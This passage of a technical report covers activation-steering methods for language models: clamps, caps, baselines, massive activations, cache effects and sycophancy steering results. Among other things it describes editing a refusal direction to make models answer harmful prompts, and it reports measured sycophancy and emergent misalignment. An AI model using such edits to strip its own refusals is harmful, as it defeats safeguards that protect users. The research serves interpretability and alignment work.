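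*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) uses a nonzero baseline for a single direction. It replaces the activation's projection on that direction with the projection of a reference point, which is a full clamp of rank 1, and then adds α times the mean difference between refusals and non-refusals. When the reference point is the non-refusal average, α = 0 moves every activation to the typical non-refusal value along the direction, and α = 1 moves it to the typical refusal value. Here α sets the final value, and the original projection is removed at every setting, including α = 0. In a partial clamp, α is the fraction of the distance moved toward the target, and α = 0 leaves the activation unchanged, so two plots with α on the axis can show quite different interventions.

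The baseline can also differ from token to token. The subspace interchange in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) runs the model on two inputs and replaces one run's values inside a subspace with the other run's. This is a full clamp with the other run's activation as b. If the two activations differ only inside the subspace, the interchange copies the whole activation.

The closest published match to a full clamp of a PCA subspace in a language model is an experiment in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a model decides where to break lines of text. The researchers averaged activations over all tokens at the same character count within a line and ran PCA on the averages. They then replaced the activations with the average for a chosen count, but only within a 6-dimensional PCA subspace, at three adjacent early layers and the last two tokens. This changed where the model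 broke lines. Character count is a narrow, well-defined quantity, so six dimensions may not be enough to steer something like sycophancy.

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) use a "low-dimensional activity clamp" to hold chosen principal components of a small recurrent network at set values while the network steers a simulated agent along a track towards a reward. When they clamped the first two components to values typical of places far from the reward, the agent never stopped. Clamping them to values typical of the reward zone, or of places just before it, made the agent stop everywhere on the track.

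The rescaling edit of Chen and colleagues looks different, but it contains a partial clamp. They centre the activation on a mean μ, multiply the part inside the subspace by β² and the part outside by β. Taking out a common factor β gives

h′ = μ + β[(h − μ) − (1 − β)P(h − μ)]

The expression in square brackets is a partial clamp with baseline μ and strength α = 1 − β, and the factor in front rescales the whole activation, both inside and outside the subspace. This rearrangement is a derivation, not how Chen and colleagues describe their method. Their range of β from 0.5 to 1.8 corresponds to α from 0.5 down to −0.8. Their results can't substitute for results about a clamp, because the common factor changes the length of the whole activation and therefore the relative weight of what later layers add.

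### Capping

A cap edits only the activations that have passed a threshold. Lu and colleagues use

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h,v⟩ is the dot product h·v and τ is the threshold. Let v = (1, 0, 0) and τ = 2. A token at (−1, 4, 3) has projection −1, so the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3v moves the token to (2, 4, 3). A token at (5, 4, 3) has projection 5, the minimum of 3 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. Replacing min by max turns the floor into a ceiling.

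The formula works only if v has length 1. If v had length 3 and the dot product were −1, the edit would again add 3v, which would raise the dot product by 3 × 9 = 27, to 26 instead of 2. Anyone who uses a mean difference as v must first divide it by its length.

How often a cap acts depends on where ordinary activations lie relative to its threshold. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, thresholds calibrated on English text do not transfer to other languages. If a language's default activations lie below the minimum set on English text, the cap will edit ordinary replies in that language.

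*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a cap that sets a floor on the cosine similarity between h and a direction v, rather than on the projection of h onto v. The cosine also depends on the part of h orthogonal to v. With a floor of 5/13, for example, a projection of 5 is enough if the orthogonal part has length 12, because h then has length 13. If the orthogonal part has length 24, the projection must be at least 10. The minimum projection therefore rises with the length of the activation, which seems sensible because the next layer normalises the stream before using it.

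The extension of the cap to several dimensions is derived here, not taken from a published method. The obvious extension, limiting each coordinate separately, gives results that depend on the choice of basis. Suppose each coordinate must stay within 3 of the baseline and a token's gap from the baseline is (4, 0). The limit cuts the gap to (3, 0). If the basis is rotated by 45 degrees, the same gap has coordinates of about 2.83 and −2.83, both within the limit, so the token is not edited. One-sided limits are worse, because flipping the sign of a component turns a floor into a ceiling. PCA does not reliably fix the basis, because when two components have similar variances, a slightly different sample of texts can rotate them within the plane they span.

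A limit on distance avoids this. Let R = |P(h − b)| be the distance from the baseline inside the subspace and ρ the largest distance allowed. If R is at most ρ, leave h alone. Otherwise apply

h′ = h − (1 − ρ/R)P(h − b)

which is a partial clamp whose strength depends on the token. It brings the activation back to distance ρ and uses only P, so rotations and sign flips make no difference. In the worked example, R = 4.47 for h = (5, −2, 7), and a limit of 2.24 gives a strength of 0.5 and the result (3, −1, 7). The token at (1, 0, 3) has R = 0 and stays where it is.

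A drawback of the distance limit is that it restrains deviations towards more honesty as much as those towards less, whereas Lu and colleagues' cap restrains drift in only one direction. The limit also uses the same scale for every component, so a component with a standard deviation of 10 will trigger it far more often than one with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the distance fixes this imbalance. If the distance uses the full covariance matrix inside the subspace, the result still does not depend on the basis.

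### How large the edit is

The same α can mean a tiny edit or a huge one, depending on the subspace and the baseline. The following formula for the average size is again a derivation. Let μ now be the mean of the activations that the hook edits, and λ_j their variance along component v_j. The gap splits into h − μ and μ − b. Squaring and averaging over tokens removes the cross term, because h − μ averages to zero. What remains is

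mean squared size of the edit = α²(λ₁ + … + λ_k + |P(μ − b)|²)

The formula holds for the two tokens in the worked example. Their coordinates in the subspace are (5, −2) and (1, 0), so their mean is (3, −1) and their variances are 4 and 1. The mean differs from the baseline by (2, −1), whose squared length is 5. For a full clamp, the formula gives a mean squared edit length of 4 + 1 + 5 = 10. Computing the edits directly gives squared lengths of 20 and 0, which also average 10.

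The clamp has two effects. On average, it adds the fixed vector αP(b − μ), as additive steering would. It also reduces variation between tokens, changing the variance along each clamped component from λ_j to (1 − α)²λ_j. If the baseline b equals the mean μ, the average shift is zero and the clamp only reduces variation. A baseline far from the mean makes the clamp behave more like additive steering.

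Doubling α quadruples the mean squared size of the edit, and adding a component never reduces it. For example, if the baseline equals the mean and the first three components have variances of 16, 4 and 4, a full clamp (α = 1) of the first component has a mean squared size of 16, and a full clamp of all three has 24. Matching the two sizes would require lowering α to about 0.82 for the larger subspace. Comparing ranks at a fixed α therefore changes both the dimensions clamped and the size of the edit.

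The variances must come from the activations that the hook will edit. If the PCA used class averages or paired differences, its squared singular values don't give these variances. Measuring them takes one extra pass over ordinary text to record the projections on each component. The largest edits are worth examining as well as the average, because a clamp makes its largest edits where the activation is farthest from the baseline. The few token positions with massive activations can dominate the mean edit size if the subspace overlaps the coordinates where those activations occur.

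A random-subspace control of equal rank usually makes a much smaller edit because it contains, on average, only k/d of the squared gap, or about 0.2 percent when d = 5,120 and k = 10. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports this weakness in its own control, which matched the rank, layers and operation but not the share of the stream that the edit removed. Researchers can use the formula to calculate the size of the mismatch before generating any text.

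### The hook in pseudocode

```
Once, before generating:
    V  = d × k matrix with orthonormal columns
    c  = b V                      # baseline coordinates, k numbers

In every forward pass, at the chosen layer:
    H  = layer output             # one row of d numbers per token
    Z  = H V                      # current coordinates
    E  = α (Z − c) Vᵀ             # the edit for each token
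    set E to zero for tokens that should stay unedited
    return H − E
```

For a cap on distance, the code computes a separate α for each row from the length of Z − c.

The code never builds P. Multiplying by the full matrix would take d² multiplications per token at any rank, or 16.8 million for d = 4,096. Projecting into the subspace and back takes 2kd, or about 82,000 for k = 10. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has over 200 million weights and uses roughly one multiplication per weight per token, so the clamp adds about 0.04 percent to the layer's arithmetic. With the 100 components that Chen and colleagues used on this model, it would add 0.4 percent. In practice, calling the hook may well take longer than the arithmetic.

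Many open models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 1,000, neighbouring values are 4 or more apart, so a change of 1 to a coordinate of that size is lost in rounding. Computing Z and E in 32-bit numbers prevents errors from building up in the sums, although the result is still rounded when it goes back into the stream. The columns of V must also keep a length of 1. If rounding or a careless conversion gives a column a length of 1.02, a full clamp removes 1.02², or 104 percent, of the gap along it.

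Setting α to 0 or 1 tests the implementation. With α = 0, the hooked model should reproduce the unedited one. With α = 1, the coordinates after the edit should equal c, and applying the edit again should change nothing beyond rounding. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) measures whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. It describes generating both the edited and the unedited answers with the same implementation, so that only the presence of the hooks differs. Because the edit also changes the model's initial answers, the comparison includes only questions that the model initially answered correctly both with and without the edit.

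### Which point in the layer

A hook can edit the residual stream as it enters a layer, between attention and the MLP, or after the MLP, which is the same point as the entrance to the next layer. Lu and colleagues apply their cap after the MLP. Marshall and colleagues also edit a layer's output, and they do so for all tokens so that no information can flow around the edit through the residual connections.

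Clamping a sublayer's output before the layer adds it to the stream changes the update but not what the stream already contains. Suppose the stream has a value of 5 along a direction, the MLP adds 2, and the baseline is 1. Clamping the stream after the addition sets its value to 1. Clamping the MLP's output instead changes the 2 to 1, so the stream ends up at 6. Clamping the normalised vector that a sublayer takes as input changes what that sublayer computes but does not directly change the stream.

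*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise describes the residual stream as a full bottleneck for the computation at the last token. It reports searching the stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, for a subspace that no later component reads, and finding none. Clamping any subspace can therefore disturb something that a later layer reads.

Layers after the hook can write into the subspace again. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* deals with this by removing its direction at all three points in every layer, a much heavier intervention than a single hook. Wherever the clamp runs, P and b should come from activations recorded at that point, because attention and the MLP each shift the mean and the variances.

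### Prompt tokens, generated tokens and the attention cache

At each layer, attention reads earlier tokens through two vectors computed from each token's activations. The key determines how much attention the token receives, and the value carries the information passed on. As *Moment-KV* (2026) describes, a model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and caches all its keys and values. It then generates one token at a time, adding one key and one value per layer at each step. After a prompt of M tokens and T generated tokens, each layer's cache has M + T entries, and the model never recomputes the old ones.

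A hook on the output of layer 10 changes the key-value cache entries at layer 11 and above. The entries at layers 1 to 10 match those an unedited model would store for the same text. With a single hook, the activations that reach the hook also match those of an unedited model, so a researcher can calculate every edit afterwards from an ordinary forward pass over that text. With hooks at several layers, this is true only of the earliest one.

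If the clamp covers both the prompt and the generated tokens, every key-value cache entry above the hooked layer comes from clamped activations. If it covers only generated tokens, the prompt's cache entries are unchanged, and later layers can still read the removed information from them. Such a clamp also misses the first token of the answer unless it includes the last prompt token, because the model predicts the first answer token from that position. If the clamp covers only the prompt, the edited entries stay in the cache and continue to influence the answer after the clamp stops.

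The prompt can contribute considerably to a model's behaviour. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) replaces cached keys and values to find where behaviours from narrow fine-tuning arise. The positions that mattered were the tokens of the system prompt, the fixed tokens that mark chat turns, and the last token of the prompt. The paper also cites an experiment in which most instruction-tuned models became more harmful when given the cache of their untuned base versions. Neither experiment used a clamp, but both suggest that clamping only response tokens can miss part of what drives a behaviour.

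Leaving the prompt unedited still has a practical benefit, because a server that handles many requests with the same long system prompt can compute the prompt's cache once and use it for both edited and unedited answers. The closest evidence on how this affects performance concerns adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for a particular task. *KV-Cache Patching* cites work in which standard adapters for question answering and mathematics lost only a few points when they ran on the base model's cache.

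Changing the clamp settings in the middle of a conversation leaves the cache with keys and values computed under both the old and new settings. If someone removes the hook after the third reply, for example, the fourth reply will still attend to keys and values from clamped activations. A clean comparison requires clearing the cache and processing the conversation again.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) treats the spread of an edit through the cache as a general drawback of activation steering, because the hook acts again at each step and the effects can amplify. The paper's alternative is to add a vector to the cached keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, and then generate without a hook. Clamping is less prone to part of this problem, because a clamp at each layer removes only the remaining gap to its target, while additive hooks at several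 layers each add their full vector. However, a clamp does not stop effects from accumulating outside the subspace.

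## Choosing the baseline

A full clamp gives every activation the same k coordinates inside the subspace, namely those of the baseline b. Each common candidate for b rests on its own assumption:

| Baseline | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Zero | The behaviour is absent where the projection is zero |
| Mean over general text | Ordinary text shows a neutral amount of the behaviour and resembles the text the hook will edit |
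| Mean at the same token position | Position accounts for the differences between tokens that the model needs |
| Mean over the model's normal behaviour | One value suits every token of an acceptable reply |
| Percentile of normal behaviour | Variation within the normal range is harmless |
| Matched run | A second run is available that differs only in the behaviour |

In a hypothetical example, a larger projection on some direction means more sycophancy. Honest replies have an average projection of −6 with a standard deviation of 1, sycophantic replies average −2, and encyclopedia text averages −5.

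| Baseline | Value | Change to an honest token at −6 | Change to a sycophantic token at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +6 | +2 |
| Mean over encyclopedia text | −5 | +1 | −3 |
| Mean over honest replies | −6 | 0 | −4 |
| Ceiling at the 75th percentile of honest replies | −5.3 | 0 | −3.3 |

The clamp to zero makes both tokens more sycophantic than a typical sycophantic reply.

### Why zero is arbitrary

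Marshall and colleagues argue that zero is a poor default because most behaviours are present to some degree in a model's typical activations, and those activations often lie far from the origin. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) illustrates how this offset can hide nearly everything else in GPT-2 XL. The post averages activations over fantasy stories, science fiction and sports stories at the 29th of 48 layers, and lists the vocabulary entries each average points to most strongly. All three lists begin with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". Once the overall mean is subtracted, the fantasy list begins with "Elven" and "warrior", and the science-fiction list with "cosmic" and "interstellar". These few examples are not a systematic test.

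Normalisation depends on the origin because it measures an activation's length from zero. ojorgensen guesses that this is why the offset exists. Without an offset, normalisation would turn a weak feature 0.5f and a strong one 5f into the same vector. With an offset c, the sums c + 0.5f and c + 5f point in different directions, so they remain distinct for later layers after normalisation. If the guess is right, clamping to zero can remove part of the offset that later layers need to recover the strength of other features.

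Zeroing a direction can also break a model. Hermes Eagle, a recurrent network from the RWKV v5 family, produced meaningless strings of characters when Marshall and colleagues zeroed the projection of its activations on the refusal direction. It wrote coherent text when they used the average over non-refusals as the baseline instead. After inspecting the activations, they concluded that zeroing was too strong an edit in this model, though not in Llama 2.

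### Zero baselines during training

Much of the argument about zero baselines concerns concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a 2025 method that edits activations during training rather than at inference. A hook sets the activations' projections onto chosen directions to zero, so the model must learn the task without them. In some experiments, those directions came from PCA on the differences between a model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

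An appendix to *Persona Vectors* (2025) suggests why CAFT reduced evil and sycophantic behaviour. The original model's projections on the relevant directions were negative, so setting them to zero moved the activations towards the unwanted behaviour. This can help during training because, if the hook already produces the behaviour in the training data, the weights need to change less to fit the data, and the behaviour disappears when the hook is removed. The paper calls doing this deliberately "preventative steering". At inference, the same edit would just make the model more sycophantic, as in the example above.

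CAFT's developers replied in a public discussion that they wanted to stop the model from using the subspace to learn the behaviour, and that any constant would do this. This works because a full clamp sets the part of the activation inside the subspace to Pb whatever the weights are, so a weight change that alters only this part does not affect the loss, and training gets no signal to make it. The developers agreed that zero was an arbitrary choice and that the constant could still matter by changing what the model has left to learn.

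They also tested the two effects separately on two models. In one variant, the hook still zeroed the projection, but the gradient calculation treated the subtracted part as a fixed vector, so training could still adjust the weights through the subspace. This worked nearly as well as CAFT in one model and did nothing in the other. In the model where it failed, blocking only the gradients recovered most of CAFT's effect. The *Persona Vectors* hypothesis therefore cannot explain every case. Neither variant shows whether zero lies on the more or the less misaligned side of normal behaviour. A critic in the same discussion proposed testing this directly by zeroing the directions in the original model, without any training, and seeing how its answers change. Anyone who plans to clamp to zero at inference can run the same test.

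Later experiments also found that results from training do not fully carry over to inference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* clamps a rank-4 subspace to zero in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Clamping it throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to none, while clamping a random subspace left them at 27.5 percent. Applying the clamp at inference to a model already fine-tuned on this advice removed only 36 percent of the misalignment. Both experiments used zero as the baseline, so they do not show whether another baseline would have removed more.

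The paper also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that fits the logic of preventative steering in reverse. Pushing a 7-billion-parameter model's activations away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent, whereas using a random vector of the same length lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to training compensating for the push. They ran each condition only once.

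### Replacing the first component by its mean

A mean avoids the arbitrary origin, but the choice of tokens to average over can matter just as much. Delisle and Tan tested this with a full clamp of rank 1 at the middle layer of eight models. They replaced the projection on the first principal component of raw activations with its mean over all tokens, or with its mean at the same token position. As controls, they removed the second component or a random direction, averaging the random results over five directions. The table gives each model's unedited cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token, and the change in that loss after each edit:

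| Model | Unedited loss | Change with overall mean | Change with position mean | Change without second component | Change without random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | +0.799 | +0.004 | +0.290 | +0.009 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.975 | +0.223 | +0.079 | +0.022 | +0.011 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | +0.545 | +0.143 | +0.025 | +0.013 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | +0.411 | +0.303 | +0.078 | +0.001 |
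| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | +2.010 | 0.000 | +0.147 | −0.001 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | +5.865 | +1.859 | −0.003 | +0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | +0.184 | +0.003 | −0.023 | +0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | +0.330 | +0.002 | −0.094 | 0.000 |

Clamping the first component to its overall mean raises the loss from 2.600 to 4.610 in Llama and from 2.578 to 8.443 in Qwen, so the typical probability of the correct token falls by factors of about 7.5 and 350. Using the position mean instead eliminates the increase completely in Llama and almost completely in GPT-2 and both Gemma models, but leaves Qwen's loss at 4.437. Clamping a random direction raises the loss by at most 0.013 in any model. Clamping the second component does much less harm than clamping the first, and it slightly lowers the loss in Qwen and the Gemma models.

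### Massive activations

The difference between Llama and Qwen comes from where their massive activations occur. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) reports that the largest one in LLaMA2-7B is about 2,600, while the median coordinate size is 0.2. This model's massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear after layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. From layer 3 on, most of the attention from other tokens goes to these positions, so editing the activations at one of them can disturb the predictions at all later tokens.

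Sun and colleagues also replaced only these coordinates, at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B made perplexity, the exponential of the loss, infinite and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Setting them to their own means left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47 and average accuracy at 68.94 percent. The model's performance depends on the large values but not on their small variations between texts.

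This "mean" averages only the massive values, so it is very different from a mean over all tokens. Suppose each text has 100 tokens, with a projection of 1,000 at the first token and 0 at the others. The overall mean is 10, so clamping to it removes 99 percent of the large value. Clamping to the mean at each position changes nothing, because that mean is 1,000 at the first token and 0 elsewhere. If the large value instead occurs at the first full stop, and that is token 8 in a tenth of the texts, the mean at position 8 is 100. This is 900 too low in those texts and 100 too high in the rest.

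Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance the first principal component explains with and without the first token. Removing that token lowers the share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97 to 4 percent in GPT-2, but only from 96 to 92 percent in Pythia-1.4B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays above 99 percent. The position mean therefore works well only in models where the large values are confined to the start of the text.

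The text usually starts with a special beginning-of-sequence token, and leaving it out can move the large values. Without this token, the first component in Llama still explains 91 percent of the variance at positions after the first. *House of Cards* (2024) reports a similar shift in Mistral-7B, where the massive activations occur at the first full stop without the token and at the start with it. Per-position means recorded with one tokenizer setting may therefore be wrong for another.

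Restoring the projection at a later layer may not undo the effect of removing it earlier. When Delisle and Tan removed the first component from the output of an early MLP in Llama, the loss rose from 2.600 to 10.910. Putting the original projection back at the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.819.

These tests used the first principal component of raw activations, which massive activations dominate. PCA on the differences between paired responses' activations can give a subspace that overlaps much less with massive activations, because the values shared by both responses cancel out. Projecting the activations of the first token and the first few punctuation marks onto the subspace shows how much overlap remains.

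If the overlap is large, the simplest remedy is to leave the affected tokens unedited and exclude them from the baseline average. They are easy to find because their activation vectors are unusually long. In early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length, and all three selected the same activations, about 0.8 percent of the total. Removing these reduced the first component's share of the variance from at least 99 percent to below 3 percent. They used the cutoff to evaluate feature dictionaries, not to steer, so using it in a clamp goes beyond their result.

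### Which normal behaviour to average over

A steering baseline should represent the behaviour the researcher wants, in the kind of text that the hook will edit. Otherwise the clamp also removes differences unrelated to the behaviour. For example, when ojorgensen subtracted the mean over all text from the activations for sports stories, the top words included "swirling" and "clenched", which suit stories in general. Subtracting the mean over stories of many genres instead gave "applause", "spectators" and "scoreboard". Likewise, a baseline from encyclopedia text can make chat replies read more like an encyclopedia as well as less sycophantic.

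The persona space of Lu and colleagues gives a more extreme case. The default Assistant lies almost at one end of its first component, so a clamp to the average over all roles would pull the model out of its assistant character. A clamp to the average over default replies would keep it there. (Both statements follow from the geometry; Lu and colleagues did not run these clamps.)

Marshall and colleagues use the non-refusal average as the baseline in their method, affine concept editing. They wanted the same setting to produce the same behaviour whatever the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, their method came closer to this than adding a vector, which could leave the model refusing harmful prompts at a setting where it answered harmless ones.

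The control was still imperfect. Settings of −0.5 and 1.5 worked best, so the clamp had to overshoot the two class averages at 0 and 1. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their vectors may be flawed or that the edit may not erase all the information about refusal. Another possible cause is that they computed the averages at the last token of the prompt but edited all tokens, where typical values may differ. Recording the baseline at the tokens the hook will edit avoids this mismatch.

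A percentile is a suitable baseline when some variation is acceptable. Lu and colleagues, for example, use the 25th percentile of observed projections as a floor. A floor at the 25th percentile of individual token projections edits a quarter of tokens. A floor at the 25th percentile of whole-response averages edits more, because individual tokens vary more than averages do. If both are normally distributed and the tokens have three times the standard deviation of the averages, it would edit about 41 percent of ordinary tokens.

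### Baselines from a matched run

A matched run supplies a separate baseline for each token. The two runs need corresponding tokens, or the clamp will also copy differences in wording. For example, to find its subspace, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* runs the model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as careful. The careful run could serve as the baseline for the reckless one, although the paper does not use it that way.

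Delisle and Tan show how to check such an edit with a second donor run. They paired sentences of equal token length and copied the values of five features from the run on one sentence into the run on the other. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of directions. The first donor sentence had a subject of the other number, singular or plural, so copying from it should switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". In the control donor, only a noun other than the subject changed, so copying from it should not switch the preference. Gemma-2-2B behaved as expected with both donors for about 65 percent of sentences, compared with none when random features were copied. A similar control for sycophancy would copy from a run whose system prompt differs in a way unrelated to sycophancy.

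Steering a live conversation this way requires a second forward pass for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. The matched run also has to process the reply so far. If that reply is already sycophantic, activations in the matched run may reflect this, in which case the baseline will contain some of the behaviour it was meant to remove. A constant baseline recorded in advance does not have this problem.

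### Checking the baseline and what it erases

Before generating any text, a researcher can check whether the baseline lies within the normal range. The checks below are derived here, not taken from a published protocol. Record the subspace coordinates of normal tokens at the hooked layer and compute their mean m and covariance matrix C. For a baseline with coordinates c, the quantity

D² = (c − m)ᵀC⁻¹(c − m)

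measures its squared distance from the mean in units of the normal spread. If D is larger than for 99 percent of held-out normal tokens, the clamp will give the model values that it rarely encounters.

Checking each coordinate separately can miss unusual combinations of values. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. At both (2, 2) and (2, −2), each coordinate is two standard deviations from its mean, but the Mahalanobis distance D is about 2.1 for the first point and 8.9 for the second. Principal components are uncorrelated in the data used for PCA, but they can be correlated in the text that the hook edits.

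Another limitation of D is that it is zero at the mean even when no activation lies nearby. If half the tokens have a projection of −5 and half +5, the mean is 0, but no token has that value. One can detect such a gap by comparing the baseline's distance to its nearest recorded activations with the usual distances between neighbouring activations. The last check is to run the clamped model on ordinary text and compare its loss with that of the unedited model, as Delisle and Tan did.

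Even a constant baseline within the normal range erases all differences between tokens inside the subspace. A position mean preserves differences between positions, and a matched run also preserves differences in content. How much the model loses depends on whether the rest of the activation contains the same information. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four text-classification tasks and found that removing the first component changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 points in all eight models, including Qwen. The damage to Qwen's predictions therefore probably came from wrong values at a few tokens rather than lost information about content. In Llama, however, removing the component reduced the share of variance in token position that a linear model could explain from 95 to 74 percent.

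Drawing each replacement at random from recorded values would preserve the normal spread. For a PCA clamp, b would be the activation of a randomly chosen normal token. This avoids values that fall between clusters but adds noise unrelated to the text. Delisle and Tan use random draws for sparse-autoencoder features. In one version, they draw only from tokens at similar positions, using groups that widen from single positions at the start to one group for all positions from 64 onward. The same groups could also make position means practical in long conversations, where few recordings reach any given late position.

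## Steering strength

Each increase in a strength setting should bring more of the desired effect. For some behaviours, such as agreeing with users, the setting should be able to increase or decrease the behaviour, because a model that contradicts every user is no more useful than one that agrees with everyone. The text must also stay coherent across the whole range of settings used.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how consistently the measured behaviour rises or falls as steering strength increases, by comparing the order of the settings with the order of the results. It is +1 if every increase in strength raises the behaviour, −1 if every increase lowers it, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend. It ignores the size of the change, so honesty rates of 40.0, 40.1 and 40.2 percent give the same +1 as rates of 10, 50 and 90 percent.

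### PCA-guided Activation Scaling

Chen and colleagues designed PCA-guided Activation Scaling (PAS) to give steady control over sycophancy in both directions. They built 200 pairs of prompts from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For each question, they recorded the model's choice when the user gave no opinion, then picked another option as the user's mistaken belief. In the sycophantic prompt, (A) is the mistaken option, which the user favours. In the honest prompt, (A) is the model's own choice, and the user favours another letter. Both prompts end with "Answer: (A)", so the final tokens are identical and only the meaning of choosing (A) differs.

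PCA on the centred differences gives the subspace. At one layer, and at every token, the hook then computes

h′ = μ + β²zP + βr

μ is the mean of the 200 differences, zP is the part of h − μ inside the subspace, and r is the part outside it. P in this formula is the matrix with the components as its rows, not the projector. At β = 1, nothing changes. At the maximum, β = 1.8, the inside part grows 3.24-fold and the outside part 1.8-fold. At the minimum, β = 0.5, the inside part shrinks to a quarter of its size and the outside part to half.

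Chen and colleagues chose the layer and number of components for which the fraction of |h − μ|² inside the subspace best separated honest from sycophantic prompts. This was layer 25 with 100 components for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 20 with 150 components for Gemma-2-9B. A randomly chosen honest activation had a larger fraction inside the subspace than a randomly chosen sycophantic one with probability 0.94 in Qwen, 0.85 in Llama and 0.83 in Gemma. These probabilities may be too high, because they come from the same 200 pairs as the subspace.

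The tests used six values of β and three datasets. NLPClaim contains claims about language tasks, Feedback contains user preferences that may conflict with the facts, and MATH contains mathematics problems. An answer counts as honest if it gives the unbiased option and as sycophantic if it gives the user's suggestion. All other answers, including refusals, count as "other".

| Method | Honesty up | Honesty down | Sycophancy down | Sycophancy up | Rank correlation |
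|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | 13.5 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 14.5 | +0.92 |
| Additive steering | 8.2 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 | −0.12 |
| Angular steering | 2.2 | 11.8 | 2.0 | 13.2 | −0.29 |
| Conceptor | 4.0 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 5.6 | −0.23 |
| Few-shot prompts | 11.7 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 5.0 | +0.46 |

The first four columns give the largest change from the unsteered model at any setting, in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The last column gives the average rank correlation between strength and honesty. PAS shifted behaviour by 15.4 points on average, compared with 8.7 for the other four methods. On NLPClaim, for example, setting β to 0.5 cut Gemma's honesty from 39.0 to 3.7 percent.

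Chen and colleagues found that the subspace also worked, without modification, on two open-ended benchmarks. ELEPHANT contains stories whose narrators are at fault but claim innocence, and OpinionQA contains survey questions on which the user has already stated a view. With 30 examples per configuration and GPT-4o as judge, the rank correlation averaged +0.94 across six model-benchmark combinations, and the lowest was +0.77.

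Honesty rose from 57.9 to 87.0 percent for Qwen on one benchmark and from 22.2 to 41.7 percent for Llama on the other. The benchmark names are swapped between the paper's main text and its appendix. The rates exclude answers that the judge found unclear, so Qwen's are based on only 19 and 23 answers, of which 11 and 20 were honest. Chen and colleagues call the open-ended results indicative rather than definitive.

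### Problems with the comparison

The rank correlations for the other methods are hard to compare with the one for PAS. For additive steering, positive strengths push towards sycophancy, so perfect control would give −1. Its correlation of −0.12 therefore indicates weak control in the intended direction, but Chen and colleagues interpret negative correlations as a sign that stronger steering often reverses the effect. For Gemma on Feedback, honesty ranged from 83.6 percent at the most negative strength to 0.9 percent at the most positive, where more than half the answers were neither honest nor sycophantic.

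Angular steering, which Vu and Nguyen introduced in 2025, takes the part of an activation that lies in a plane containing the behaviour direction and rotates it to a set angle without changing its length. The projection on the behaviour direction is then proportional to the cosine of the angle, so over the tested range of −90° to 150° it rises to a peak at 0° and then falls. By this report's calculation, even a behaviour that followed the projection perfectly would have an absolute rank correlation with the angle of only about 0.54.

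The few-shot prompts do not form an obvious scale either, since they all demonstrate accurate answers. Some contain examples of the model resisting a wrong opinion, and others contain examples of it agreeing with a correct one.

The tests were also small. Most of the published percentages are consistent with test sets of 44 to 116 questions. With 44 questions, an honesty rate near 40 percent has a standard error of about 7 points. The results for unsteered models are inconsistent too. Qwen's honesty on Feedback is 56.9 percent at zero strength in the additive comparison but 18.1 percent with no examples in the few-shot comparison. The prompts may have differed, but this gap is larger than any average shift in the table.

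### Changing the exponents, the layer or the number of components

Chen and colleagues also tested other exponents, each part alone, and less suitable layers and numbers of components. The second column of the table below, which we calculated from the exponents, gives the factor by which the inside part grows relative to the outside part.

| Version (inside, outside) | Relative growth | Honesty up | Honesty down | Sycophancy down | Sycophancy up | Rank correlation |
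|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β², β (standard) | β | 13.5 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 14.5 | +0.92 |
| β^1.5, β | β^0.5 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 8.4 | 10.4 | +0.32 |
| β^1.5, β^0.5 | β | 7.3 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 15.3 | +0.48 |
| β^2.5, β | β^1.5 | 8.5 | 20.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 | +0.14 |
| β^2.5, β^0.5 | β² | 8.2 | 33.4 | 32.5 | 16.1 | −0.03 |
| PCA part only | – | 6.9 | 25.0 | 35.8 | 16.6 | −0.21 |
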